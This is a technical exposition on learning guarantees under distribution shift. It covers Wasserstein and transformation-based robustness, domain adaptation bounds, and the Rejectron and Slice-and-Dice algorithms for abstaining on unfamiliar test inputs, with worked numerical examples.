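*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) considers an adversary that can move inputs, with a limit only on the average transport cost, such as the average distance or squared distance moved. Changing a label can be given infinite cost, which keeps labels fixed. This adversary can leave most inputs alone and move a few far. With the same radius, it is at least as strong as an adversary with a limit on every move, as Pydi and Jog proved for average distances.

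An adversary can be much stronger when the limit applies to the average distance moved rather than to every move. In the threshold example, a limit of 0.02 on every move gives the true rule a robust error of 4%. If 0.02 is the limit on the average distance, the adversary starts with the inputs closest to the cut-off, which need the shortest moves to cross it. It can move all those within 0.141 of the cut-off, and the error rises to 28%.

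Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem to turn the limit into a price. If ℓ is the loss, c the cost of a move and ρ the average budget, the worst expected loss equals the smallest value, over all prices γ ≥ 0, of

γρ + E_P[max over z of (ℓ(z) − γc(z, x))].

They state the formula for continuous losses, but it also gives the right answer for the threshold. An adversary who moves an input across the threshold from distance s gains 1 and incurs a penalty of γs, so the move is worthwhile when s is below 1/γ. The whole expression is then 0.02γ + 1/γ, which reaches its minimum of about 0.28 at γ ≈ 7.1.

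For training, Sinha and colleagues fix a penalty on perturbations instead of a limit on how far the distribution can move. The adversary then solves a separate problem for each example. If the loss is smooth in the input and the penalty is high enough, this problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. But finding the worst perturbation of bounded size is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which isn't smooth. Their method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training, but with a high penalty it guarantees only small to moderate robustness. After training, it also gives a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss for any limit on how far the distribution can move.

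A guarantee that holds when every input moves at most r also bounds the error when only the average move is limited. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) relates the two kinds of set through Markov's inequality. If the average move is a, at most a fraction a/r of the inputs can move farther than r. Counting these as errors gives err_Q(h) ≤ R_r(h) + a/r. For an average move of 0.4/255 and r = 8/255, the last term is 5%.

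These bounds refer to P, but a learner can compute the worst-case loss only around its training sample. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) bounds the difference between the two worst-case losses when the loss changes smoothly, apart from occasional kinks. The difference is at most the usual bound for ERM plus terms that shrink as the radius shrinks or the sample grows. For a small radius, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus the radius times a measure of how steeply the loss changes with the input. Robust training therefore acts much like a penalty on steep slopes. The paper's assumptions exclude the 0–1 loss used in PAC theory, which jumps at the class boundary.

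### A bound for networks of any size

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, try to avoid any dependence on the hypothesis class. They assume that moving a training input by up to 2r changes the network's loss by at most ε on average. With probability 1 − θ, the worst expected loss over all Q within r of P then differs from the training loss by at most

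ε + M√(((2n)^(2D/r² + 1) ln 2 + 2 ln(1/θ))/m).

Here m is the number of training examples, n the number of input dimensions, M the largest possible loss, and D the largest distance between two inputs, measured by adding up the absolute differences in each coordinate.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but its exponent makes it useless for images. A small colour image has n = 3,072. If images can range from all black to all white, D is also 3,072, and for r = 8/255 the exponent is about 6.2 million. The bound is then vacuous unless m has more than 23 million digits. A larger radius reduces the exponent but makes it harder to keep ε small. Yi and colleagues note that their bounds are vacuous for large shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons.

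Their experiments are more informative. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kind of images with 15 types of corruption. These are the accuracies at the strongest level of corruption, with adversarial training that limits the change in each pixel:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 94.8% | 93.5% |
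| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 80.2% |
| Brightness | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 41.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 36.8% | 16.1% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 57.8% | 73.8% |

Adversarial training helped most with noise, which consists of many small, independent pixel changes. It lowered accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast, which change the whole image in a coordinated way. Yi and colleagues suspect that these corruptions rescale the adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet-C, a similar test with larger images, adversarial training improved accuracy for all 15 corruption types. The equivalence doesn't explain the gains or the losses at this level of corruption, because many pixels change by more than the usual training radius.

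The method also helped with text, where Yi and colleagues perturbed the numerical representations of words. They trained a language model on pairs of sentences from telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence implies the other. Its accuracy on sentences from letters rose from 82.5% to 84.1%. The distance between telephone conversations and letters is hard to determine, so this result is also evidence about the method rather than a test of the theorem.

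### Choosing the radius without seeing Q

Robustness theory can reasonably be called a theory of distribution shift. A classifier has low robust error exactly when it has low error on every distribution Q within r of P, so every theorem about robust learning, including the optimal rates and the impossibility result for proper learners, is also a theorem about these shifts.

The guarantee also needs no data from Q and no overlap between P and Q. If every scan becomes 5/255 brighter, perhaps none of the new scans could have come from the old machine. In that case a density-ratio bound is useless, but the robust guarantee still holds.

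But someone has to choose r before seeing Q. According to An and Gao, a radius can be set from theory if it only has to account for the randomness of the training sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. When the radius has to cover a changed environment, they write that it is "often fixed" and that "we hope" the result generalizes.

The radius r must be large enough for the guarantee to cover Q, but too large a radius makes the guarantee weak, because the best achievable robust error rises with r. In the threshold example, that error is 2r for moderate r. If a learner prepares for inputs to move by 0.1 but they move by only 0.01, the bound is 20% when it could have been 2%. Yi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in practice, as accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell when they increased the training radius.

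Unlabelled inputs from Q often can't show whether Q is close enough to P for the robust-error bound to apply. The infinity-Wasserstein distance depends on the farthest move, which may affect only one input in a million, so a sample can easily miss it. Allowing a fraction η of exceptions removes this problem, but comparing samples still can't show how far each image has moved, because even two samples of photographs from the same P contain hardly any pairs within 8/255 of each other. Unlabelled inputs also can't show whether the labelling rule has changed. Labelled examples from Q can, but they also let us measure the error on Q directly.

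A partial solution is to estimate or bound the robust error at many radii after training. A hospital that later learns how much its new scanner changes each pixel can then look up the corresponding estimate or bound. Training still requires choosing a radius or a penalty on distance, as well as a way to measure distance. The measure matters because a slight rotation that looks minor to a radiologist can change the pixel values a lot.

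The radius is easiest to choose when engineering knowledge limits the change, for example when a specification gives the maximum difference between two scanners. When the shift comes from a growing group of older patients, there may be no useful radius. It would have to be large enough to turn a younger patient's scan into an older patient's, and an adversary with that much freedom could probably make a healthy patient look sick.

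## Shifts described by a known family of transformations

A guarantee for small pixel changes does not cover a slight rotation of a scan. But a rotation is easy to describe as a rule that turns one image into another. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, use such rules instead of distances to describe distribution shift. Their learner receives examples from P and knows a family F of transformations, such as all rotations. Each transformation T in F produces a test distribution T(P): draw (x, y) from P, replace x with T(x) and keep the label y. The error of h on it is

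err(h, T(P)) = Pr[h(T(x)) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

One classifier has to do well on all these distributions. Let OPT be the lowest worst-case error over F that any classifier in H can achieve. The learner's worst-case error must be at most OPT + ε.

### One transformation for all examples

In robust learning, the adversary sees each example and then picks a perturbation for it. In this kind of shift, the adversary must pick one transformation in advance and apply it to every example. Robust error is therefore the worst-case loss on each example, averaged over examples, while the error under shift is the largest average loss that any single transformation can cause.

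Suppose P gives probability 1/2 to each of the inputs 0 and 10, both with label 1. F contains two transformations, "add 1" and "subtract 1". The classifier outputs 0 at the points 1 and 9, and 1 everywhere else.

| Adversary's choice | Input 0 | Input 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to both | moves to 1, wrong | moves to 11, right | 50% |
| Subtract 1 from both | moves to −1, right | moves to 9, wrong | 50% |
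| Choose separately for each input | moves to 1, wrong | moves to 9, wrong | 100% |

The worst-case error over F can be 50% while the robust error is 100%. With N transformations, the robust error is at most N times the worst-case error, because every robust mistake is an ordinary mistake under at least one transformation.

A new scanner that changes all images by the same rule fits the new model, as do some attacks. Montasser and colleagues mention attack prompts for language models and adversarial patches, which an attacker designs before seeing the images they will appear in. An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image is stronger than the model allows.

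The difference disappears if F is rich enough. In the example, adding a transformation that sends 0 to 1 and 10 to 9 would be enough. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) likewise describes the worst nearby distribution for a given classifier as the result of a single map. This map may have to treat the two labels differently, so Pydi and Jog allow one map per label. If every input has a fixed label, one map is enough.

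*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary of intermediate strength. The adversary sees the example and picks one of at most k noise distributions, but the perturbation is drawn at random from that distribution. In the agnostic case, a proper learner needs on the order of d log(k/ε)/ε² examples, ignoring the term for δ, even if each distribution covers infinitely many perturbations. If the noise is continuous, isolated hidden mistakes do no harm, because the noise hits any particular point with probability zero.

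### Uniform convergence works again

The natural learning rule is to pick the member of H whose highest training error over all transformations in F is lowest. To analyze it, note that the error of h on T(P) is the ordinary error on P of the composed classifier that maps x to h(T(x)). Let H∘F be the class of all these composed classifiers. Montasser and colleagues prove that on the order of

(VC(H∘F) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

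examples are enough, where VC(H∘F) is the VC dimension of the composed class. The proof is short:

1. By the classical theory, this many examples bring the training error of every h under every T within ε/2 of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The worst true error of the learner's choice is therefore at most its worst training error plus ε/2.
3. Its worst training error is no higher than that of the best member of H, because the learner minimized this quantity.
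4. The best member's worst training error is at most OPT + ε/2, so the learner's worst true error is at most OPT + ε.

The same proof fails for robust error because the adversary can choose a different transformation for each example, and the resulting predictions may not match those of any single classifier in H∘F.

If F contains N transformations, VC(H∘F) is at most of order d + log N. Each transformation adds at most (em/d)^d labellings of m points, and shattering m points takes 2^m labellings. With d = 10 and a million transformations, the dimension is therefore at most 60. The learner needs few extra examples because it knows the transformations and can apply all of them to each training example. In multi-distribution learning, by contrast, the learner has to collect separate data from each of N distributions, and the sample size grows linearly in N.

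### Rotations, masks and other linear maps

Some infinite families add nothing to the VC dimension. Suppose that each classifier first multiplies the input by a matrix W and then applies some function f, and that H allows every W. If T is linear, then

h(T(x)) = f(W(Tx)) = f((WT)x).

WT is also a matrix, so the composed classifier already belongs to H. The VC dimension of H∘F is therefore at most d, no matter how many linear transformations F contains.

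Rotating an image is linear in the pixel values, since each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of old ones. Applying a fixed mask, which sets certain pixels to zero, is also linear. An image with 3,072 brightness values has 2^3072 possible masks, so the bound for finite families would add a term of order 3,072, while the linear argument adds no such term. Brightening every pixel by the same amount is not strictly linear, but a bias term in the first layer can account for it.

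A mask that covers the face wherever it appears does not qualify, because no fixed matrix can produce it. The lemma also requires the first layer to be unrestricted. Montasser and colleagues include convolutional networks and transformers among their examples, but a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. Masking half an image and then convolving it is generally not equivalent to any convolution of the whole image, so the lemma doesn't directly apply to these networks.

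If the transformations are also neural networks, H∘F consists of deeper networks. The standard bound on their VC dimension is roughly proportional to depth times the number of parameters. A transformation network as large as the classifier doubles both, so it roughly quadruples the bound.

### Proper learners need more data here too

VC(H∘F) can be much larger than d, and a proper learner may then need the extra data. For every k, Montasser and colleagues construct a class with d = 1 for which proper learners need on the order of k examples. They adapt the 2019 class with hidden mistakes so that a single transformation exposes all of one classifier's mistakes.

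For k = 1, take the inputs 0, 10 and 20, all with label 1, and three transformations:

| Classifier | Outputs 0 only at | Transformation that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | add 0.1 |
| B | 10.2 | add 0.2 |
| C | 20.3 | add 0.3 |

If P is uniform over two of the three inputs, a learner that has seen only one input can't tell which classifier is perfect, as in the 2019 class. The general version has 3k inputs and one transformation for each set of k inputs. By the 2019 argument, k examples are too few for a proper learner. The logarithm of the number of transformations is of order k, so the bound for finite families is tight here up to a constant.

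Montasser and colleagues left open whether improper learners could do better. The 2026 results on majority votes imply that they can for countable families in the realizable case. Let U(x) consist of the points T(x) for all T in F. If some member of H has zero error under every T, its robust error is also zero, because a countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero. The bounds by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri then give the classical realizable sample size, however complex H∘F is.

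This argument can fail for uncountable families. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F contains every shift by up to 1, and a classifier is wrong only at the point 1. Its error is zero under each shift, but every input can be shifted to 1, so the robust error is 100%. The argument also doesn't extend to the agnostic case, where the 2026 bounds compare the learner with the lowest robust error in H, and that error can be well above OPT.

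### Using ordinary ERM to play a game

The learning rule requires a search over H and F together. If F is finite, Montasser and colleagues can replace this search with calls to ordinary ERM. In the realizable case, one call is enough if it trains on every transformed copy of every example, which practitioners call data augmentation.

In the agnostic case, augmentation minimizes the average error over F, which can leave the worst-case error high. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives an example in which one classifier has an error of 30% on every distribution, and another has 0% on half of them and 50% on the rest. ERM on the pooled data selects the second because its average error is 25%.

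To minimize the worst case, the learner plays a repeated game against the transformations:

1. Give every transformation the same weight.
2. Draw training examples at random, transform each with a T drawn according to the weights, and run ERM on the result.
3. Raise the weight of each transformation according to how often the new classifier errs under it, then return to step 2.
4. After 8 ln N/ε² rounds, stop. For each test input, use one of the classifiers from these rounds, picked at random.

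With two transformations and ε = 0.1, this takes 555 rounds. Suppose the two classifiers from the example are the only ones in H, and ERM always finds the better one for the current weights. It returns the second classifier for nine rounds, until the transformation under which that classifier has 50% error has a weight above 60%. The first classifier is then better, and the weights stop changing because its error is the same under both transformations. The final random choice has a worst-case error of 30.3%, close to the optimum of 30%.

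The method works in general because the best member of H has error at most OPT under every transformation, and therefore under any weighting of them. ERM can nearly match this in each round, and the weight updates keep the average error under any one transformation from being much higher. But with 1,000 transformations and ε = 0.05, the method requires about 22,000 rounds.

Any method that relies only on ERM can fail when the family is infinite. Suppose P contains only the point 5, with label 1, and F contains the shifts by 1, 2, 3 and so on. After training on any finite number of these shifts, ERM may return a threshold that misclassifies the point under every larger shift.

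### When some transformations are hopeless

A single transformation under which no classifier does well can make the worst-case goal useless. Montasser and colleagues illustrate this with three classifiers:

| Classifier | Error under T₁ | Error under T₂ | Error under T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| h₂ | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| h₃ | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three have the same worst-case error, so the learner may return h₃. If nobody knows which transformations matter, a better rule is to choose the classifier whose training error is at most ε under as many transformations as possible. If some classifier in H has true error at most ε/3 under k transformations, then, given enough data, the chosen classifier has true error at most 3ε under at least k transformations. For example, h₁ has 1% error under two transformations, so with ε = 3% the chosen classifier has at most 9% error under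 at least two. The required sample size is of order (VC(H∘F) ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The training errors also show which transformations the chosen classifier handles. The learner can give more weight to transformations that seem likely, but the one that occurs in use may still be one for which it accepted high error. Alternatively, the learner can subtract from each error the lowest error that H can achieve under that transformation, and minimize the largest difference. This keeps a transformation under which every classifier in H has high error from hiding how the classifiers differ under the others.

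### Can a large enough family cover every shift?

Montasser and colleagues suggest that an expressive family of transformations can handle arbitrary changes in the inputs. They cite Brenier's theorem, a result about the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) states that if the inputs under P have a probability density, and the inputs under both P and Q have finite average squared length, then some map turns the input distribution under P into the one under Q. The density matters because a map sends each point to only one place, so it can't divide probability concentrated at a single point.

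The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a family large enough to contain it can be too complex to learn with. If F contains every map and H contains a classifier that uses both labels, H∘F contains every possible classifier, because a map can send each input to a point that the classifier assigns either label. On an infinite input space, H∘F therefore has infinite VC dimension. Small movements can have a similar effect. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a class on the real line whose VC dimension rises from 1 to infinity once inputs can move, however small the permitted distance.

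A true guarantee can be useless even when the transformations add no complexity. On the real line, Brenier's maps never reverse the order of two points, so a threshold composed with any of them is still a threshold, and the VC dimension stays at 1 even when all the maps are allowed. But some of these maps push every input to the right of the cut-off, and others push every input to the left. If the two labels are equally common, OPT is therefore 50%, which is no better than guessing. A mask that covers the whole image has the same effect. It is linear, so it doesn't increase the required sample size, but each classifier then gives every image the same label.

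The transformation must also preserve the correct labels, which Brenier's theorem does not guarantee because it concerns only the inputs. Suppose the inputs under P are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those under Q from 0.5 to 1.5, and the correct label under both is 1 below 0.60 and 0 above. Brenier's map adds 0.5 to each input, so it moves an input from 0.2 to 0.7 and keeps its label 1, although the correct label at 0.7 is 0. The threshold that is perfect on T(P) has its cut-off at 1.10, so it mislabels the inputs between 0.60 and 1.10, which make up half of Q.

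No other map would help in this example, because 60% of the labels are 1 under P, and therefore under T(P) for every map T, but only 10% are 1 under Q. For the same reason, no choice of F covers an outbreak that changes the share of sick patients. If the label frequencies match and every input has a fixed label, we can apply Brenier's theorem to each class separately and combine the two maps, provided each class meets the theorem's conditions. But choosing a family that contains the combined map without many harmful ones requires knowing how the labels behave.

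*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* assumes such knowledge, using transformations that change only features that do not cause the label. If the learner has all of these transformations, or a suitable subset, data from one distribution are enough to find a model with the best possible worst-case performance. Brenier's theorem is therefore a weak reason to choose a very large family, and in practice the guarantee is useful when someone can justify excluding most maps.

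### Learning the map, or sampling the shifts

Montasser and colleagues proposed training two neural networks against each other, one as the classifier and one as the transformation, but left this for later work. Their experiment permuted uniformly random bits, which leaves the distribution unchanged, so it did not test a distribution shift.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues train a network to act as the adversary's map. They allow any map but, like Sinha and colleagues, penalize movement. Their penalty uses the average squared distance that points move, so the best map reaches its set of destinations with the smallest possible average. For example, if a map sends 0 to 5 and 1 to 4, the squared distances add up to 34. Swapping the destinations produces the same set of points and reduces the sum to 32.

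Standard attacks, which optimize each example separately, can miss such savings when the data have two or more dimensions. A network designed to prevent this waste gave the strongest overall robustness in experiments on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

Dwork and colleagues assume no known transformations. Their learner collects data from a random sample of distributions, such as hospitals, and must have an error of at most τ on all but a fraction γ of new ones. If some member of H has an error safely below τ − α on every hospital, then d log(1/α)/γ hospitals are enough, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, that is about 230 hospitals for d = 10 and α = γ = 0.1. Far fewer can be enough if the hospitals are similar. The learner does not need a description of how hospitals differ, but it needs data from many of them, and the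 new hospital must come from the same population as the sampled ones.

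## Arbitrary test inputs, when the classifier may abstain

Every guarantee so far restricts Q. Its inputs must lie near those of P, result from a known family of transformations, or occur at most W times as often as under P, or Q itself must come from a population of distributions that the learner has sampled. Without such a restriction, a classifier that must label every input has no guarantee, however large the training sample. A guarantee is possible if the learner has unlabelled inputs from Q and the classifier may abstain on some inputs.

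### Why a learner that always answers can fail

Let H be the class of classifiers that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1 and has label 0, and Q contains only the input 5. The true interval could run from 4 to 6 or from 8 to 9. Both fit the training data but disagree at 5, so either label there would be wrong for one of them. More data from P can't rule out either interval.

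Q doesn't have to be far from P for this to happen. If 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true interval can fit between two neighbours, and all of Q's inputs can fall in that gap.

Neither abstention nor test data helps much without the other. A learner that has seen no test inputs can't tell which of the roughly 1,000 gaps Q will use, so to be safe it would have to abstain in all of them, and therefore on nearly every input from P. With a sample from Q, it can limit abstention to the gaps where many test inputs fall. A learner that can't abstain may know that Q contains only the input 5 and still have no way to find that input's label.

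### Bounding the error with unlabelled test inputs

Researchers call it domain adaptation when a learner has labelled data from P and few or no labels from Q, but must answer every input. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound. For every h in H,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + div(P, Q) + λ.

Any two members of H disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q. The divergence div(P, Q) is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err_P(g) + err_Q(g) over all g in H.

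The proof compares h with this g. Wherever h is wrong on an input from Q, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree under Q is at most div(P, Q) higher than under P. Under P, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most err_P(h) + err_P(g). Adding these up gives the bound.

In the earlier threshold example, the inputs under P were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true cut-off was 0.60, and the learner returned 0.64. If every input under Q lies between these cut-offs, the true and learned rules disagree on 4% of inputs under P and 100% of inputs under Q. The divergence is 0.96, λ is 0, and the bound is 0.04 + 0.96 = 100%, which equals the actual error. The bound is loose if Q is instead spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, because the divergence is then 0.5 and the bound is 54%, while the actual error is still 4%.

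Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence if H has finite VC dimension. But λ depends on labels from Q, so the learner has to assume it is small. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show that this assumption can't be avoided. They consider three conditions: P and Q have similar inputs, some member of H has low error on both, and the labelling rule is the same for both. If either of the first two fails, the other two are not enough for any learner without labels from Q.

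The interval example violates the first condition. For an example that violates the second, let P be uniform over the even thousandths from 0.002 to 1, all with label 1, and let Q be uniform over the odd thousandths from 0.001 to 0.999. Any two thresholds disagree about equally often under P and Q, so the divergence is only 0.2%. The learner gets the same data whether the odd thousandths have label 1 or label 0, but a rule that always outputs 1 is perfect on Q in the first case and always wrong on Q in the second.

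A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Ben David and colleagues find pairs of problems that the learner cannot distinguish, yet this reweighting greatly improves the result on one and makes it much worse on the other.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the required number of examples can grow without limit as the input space grows, even if P and Q are closely related and some classifier in a small class makes no errors on Q. For example, suppose P is uniform over a million locations and Q is uniform over an unknown half of them. The label is 1 on Q's half and 0 on the rest, or the other way round, and H contains only "always 1" and "always 0". To find out which is right on Q, the learner needs a labelled input from P at a location that also appears in its unlabelled sample from Q. With 1,000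 inputs in each sample, it can expect one such match, but with a billion locations it would need far more data. The density ratio never exceeds 2, but the density-ratio bound doesn't help because both rules have an error of 50% under P. Ben-David and Urner also found that, in general, most of the data can be unlabelled. In this example, 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled inputs work as well as 1,000 of each.

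### A guarantee for any P and Q

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained the first guarantee for arbitrary P and Q by combining unlabelled test inputs with abstention. In their model, called PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a selective classifier, which consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. Some member f of H must give the correct label for every input from either distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, two rates must add up to at most ε:

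- the error on Q, which is the probability that a test input is in S and h mislabels it;
- the abstention rate on P, which is the probability that an input from P is outside S.

The guarantee limits abstention on P, even though the classifier will be used on Q. No learner can limit abstention on Q in general, since abstaining is the only safe choice in the example with the single test input 5. The limit on P rules out the trivial solution of never answering.

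The error is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all test inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. A classifier that answers only 2% of Q and gets half of those wrong has an error of 1%.

### Searching for disagreement

Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. It takes m labelled training examples, m unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance ε:

1. Run ERM on the training examples to get h. At first, h answers every input.
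2. Among the members of H that agree with h on all training examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that h still answers.
3. If it disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Ordinary ERM can do the search in step 2. The learner builds an artificial dataset with m + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels them, and one copy of each test input that h still classifies, with the opposite label. Misclassifying one training example adds more errors than misclassifying all the test inputs, so ERM's output always agrees with h on the training examples. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

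The error on the test sample is low because the true rule f is one of the candidates in step 2. It agrees with h on the training data, since both label all of it correctly. If h were still answering more than a fraction ε of the test inputs wrongly, f would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm would continue.

Abstention is rare on P because the algorithm never abstains on a training example. The region where it abstains depends on h and fewer than 1/ε other members of H, so its complexity is of order d/ε. By the classical argument for the realizable case, a region of this complexity that contains none of m draws from P has probability of order d/(εm), up to logarithmic factors. A smaller ε reduces the error on Q but allows more abstention on P. Choosing ε of order √(d/m) balances the two.

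The theorem's logarithmic factors and constants make its guarantee weaker than this rate alone. For d = 10, δ = 0.01, 100,000 training examples and 100,000 test inputs, it guarantees an error of at most 20% on Q and an abstention rate of at most 10% on P.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can improve on √(d/m) for every class. Reaching a total of ε can therefore take on the order of d/ε² examples even though some member of H is perfect, whereas ordinary and robust learning would then need only on the order of d/ε. To see where the square root comes from, suppose m = 10,000 and there are 100 rare locations, each with probability 1/10,000 under P and 1/100 under Q. At most one of them has label 1. The training sample misses about 37 of the locations. If the one with label 1 is among them, answering 0 at all 37 gives an error of 1% on Q, and abstaining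 at all 37 gives an abstention rate of 0.37% on P. Both are of order 1/√m. Without a shift, the same mistake would give an error of only 0.01%.

### The algorithm on intervals

In the earlier example, the 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have label 0. The learner now also has 1,000 test inputs: 600 spread like the training inputs, 300 between the neighbouring training inputs 0.500 and 0.501, and 100 at 5. Here ε is 5%, and h outputs 0 on all of these inputs. The candidates are intervals that contain no training inputs.

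| Round | Interval that disagrees most with h | Share of test inputs in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 0.500 and 0.501 | about 30% | abstain there |
| 2 | around 5 | 10% | abstain there |
| 3 | some other gap | well below 5% | stop |

The final classifier abstains on about 40% of the test inputs but on no more than about 0.1% of P, and it outputs 0 everywhere else. If the true interval lies in one of the two rejected places, the classifier makes no mistakes on the test sample. If the interval lies in another gap, the classifier can be wrong only on the few test inputs in that gap. The general theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for samples of this size and δ = 0.01, namely that the abstention rate on P and the error rate on the test inputs can both be kept below 22%.

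All 300 inputs in the cluster may have label 0, in which case the classifier abstained unnecessarily. Each input looks normal by itself because it lies very close to training inputs with label 0, and only the cluster is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 and used after COVID-19 appeared, when many similar new scans could arrive together.

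### An adversary without limits

The argument for low error holds for any list of test inputs, not just independent draws from Q, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing h, the training data and the algorithm's code. If the adversary finds one mistake and repeats it thousands of times, f disagrees with h on every copy, and the algorithm abstains on enough of the test inputs to bring the error back below ε.

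Suppose the adversary starts with a real test set from P and replaces any number of inputs. With probability 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on only a small fraction of the original test set, of order √(d/m) up to logarithmic factors. This holds whatever the adversary does, because the bound covers every region that Rejectron could choose. The adversary can also add correctly labelled training examples, but it can't change the labelling rule. Rejectron must see the test inputs before it decides which to answer, which an online platform could arrange by checking each day's images in one batch.

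Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters, using lower-case letters as training data. Half of each test set came from P, and the other half contained either capitals or thousands of nearly identical copies of a few misclassified images. Their simplified method trains one classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and abstains on any input that clearly looks like a test input. At a suitable setting, it had low error on both test sets and rarely abstained on P. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without using test data, was wrong on only 0.8% of the inputs it answered in the test set with capitals, but it failed on the repeated images.

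Rejectron itself would not work with a class that can fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, as large neural networks often can. Some classifier in the class then agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on every test input, so Rejectron abstains on the whole test set in the first round, even if Q = P. The theorem does not rule this out, because d is then at least 2m and the bound exceeds 100%.

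### When abstention is total

The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance, which is the smallest fraction of inputs one has to replace to turn P into Q. If the two distributions don't overlap, this distance is 1 and the classifier may abstain on everything. Even a new scanner that makes every pixel slightly brighter can eliminate the overlap.

The density-ratio bound also applies to abstentions, so the abstention rate on Q is at most W times the rate on P. In the earlier example of a change in age groups, W is 10 and the total variation distance is 0.45. If the classifier abstains on 1% of inputs from P, it therefore abstains on at most 10% of inputs from Q, whereas the total variation bound only guarantees at most 46%.

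*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) instead assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention. Its loss bound is the usual bound for P = Q plus that penalty times the total variation distance between P and Q. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and an abstention 0.1, the change in age groups adds at most 0.045.

All this assumes that some member of H is perfect on both distributions. If the best member has an error of up to η on each, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee to keep both the error on Q and the abstention rate on P below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Rejectron's dependence on η is close to the best possible, but because of the square root, even a small η can force a much larger error or abstention rate.

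### The computational cost

Each round of Rejectron runs ERM on partly artificial labels that usually no member of H fits perfectly. This is the agnostic problem, which is NP-hard even for halfspaces. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that PQ learning requires only a weaker task, reliable learning, and that an efficient algorithm for either gives one for the other. A reliable learner must produce almost no false positives and find nearly as many true positives as the best member of H that has no false positives. The same must also be possible with positives and negatives swapped.

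The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier c, then treats the inputs with c(x) = 0 and c(x) = 1 separately. For the first group, it mixes examples from P, with their true labels, and inputs from Q, all labelled 1. A reliable learner then looks for a region that contains many of the inputs from Q but almost none of the 0-labelled inputs from P. The algorithm abstains on that region and repeats the search. The true rule f is always a possible answer for the reliable learner, because it labels every example from P correctly and assigns 1 to every test input that c wrongly labels 0. The search therefore continues until few such inputs remain.

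Splitting the inputs by predicted label is necessary. Suppose the classifiers are lines through the origin, P contains two opposite points u and −u, and Q contains both of these plus another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the classifier must abstain on the second pair. But a line through the origin gives opposite points opposite labels, so it can't separate one pair from the other. After the split, each group contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

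PQ learning appears to be between ordinary and agnostic learning in difficulty. Parity rules show that it can be easier than agnostic learning, where nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them. If the training data contains 110 and 011, their labels determine the label of their bitwise sum, 101. A learner can therefore answer every input that is a sum of training inputs and abstain on the rest.

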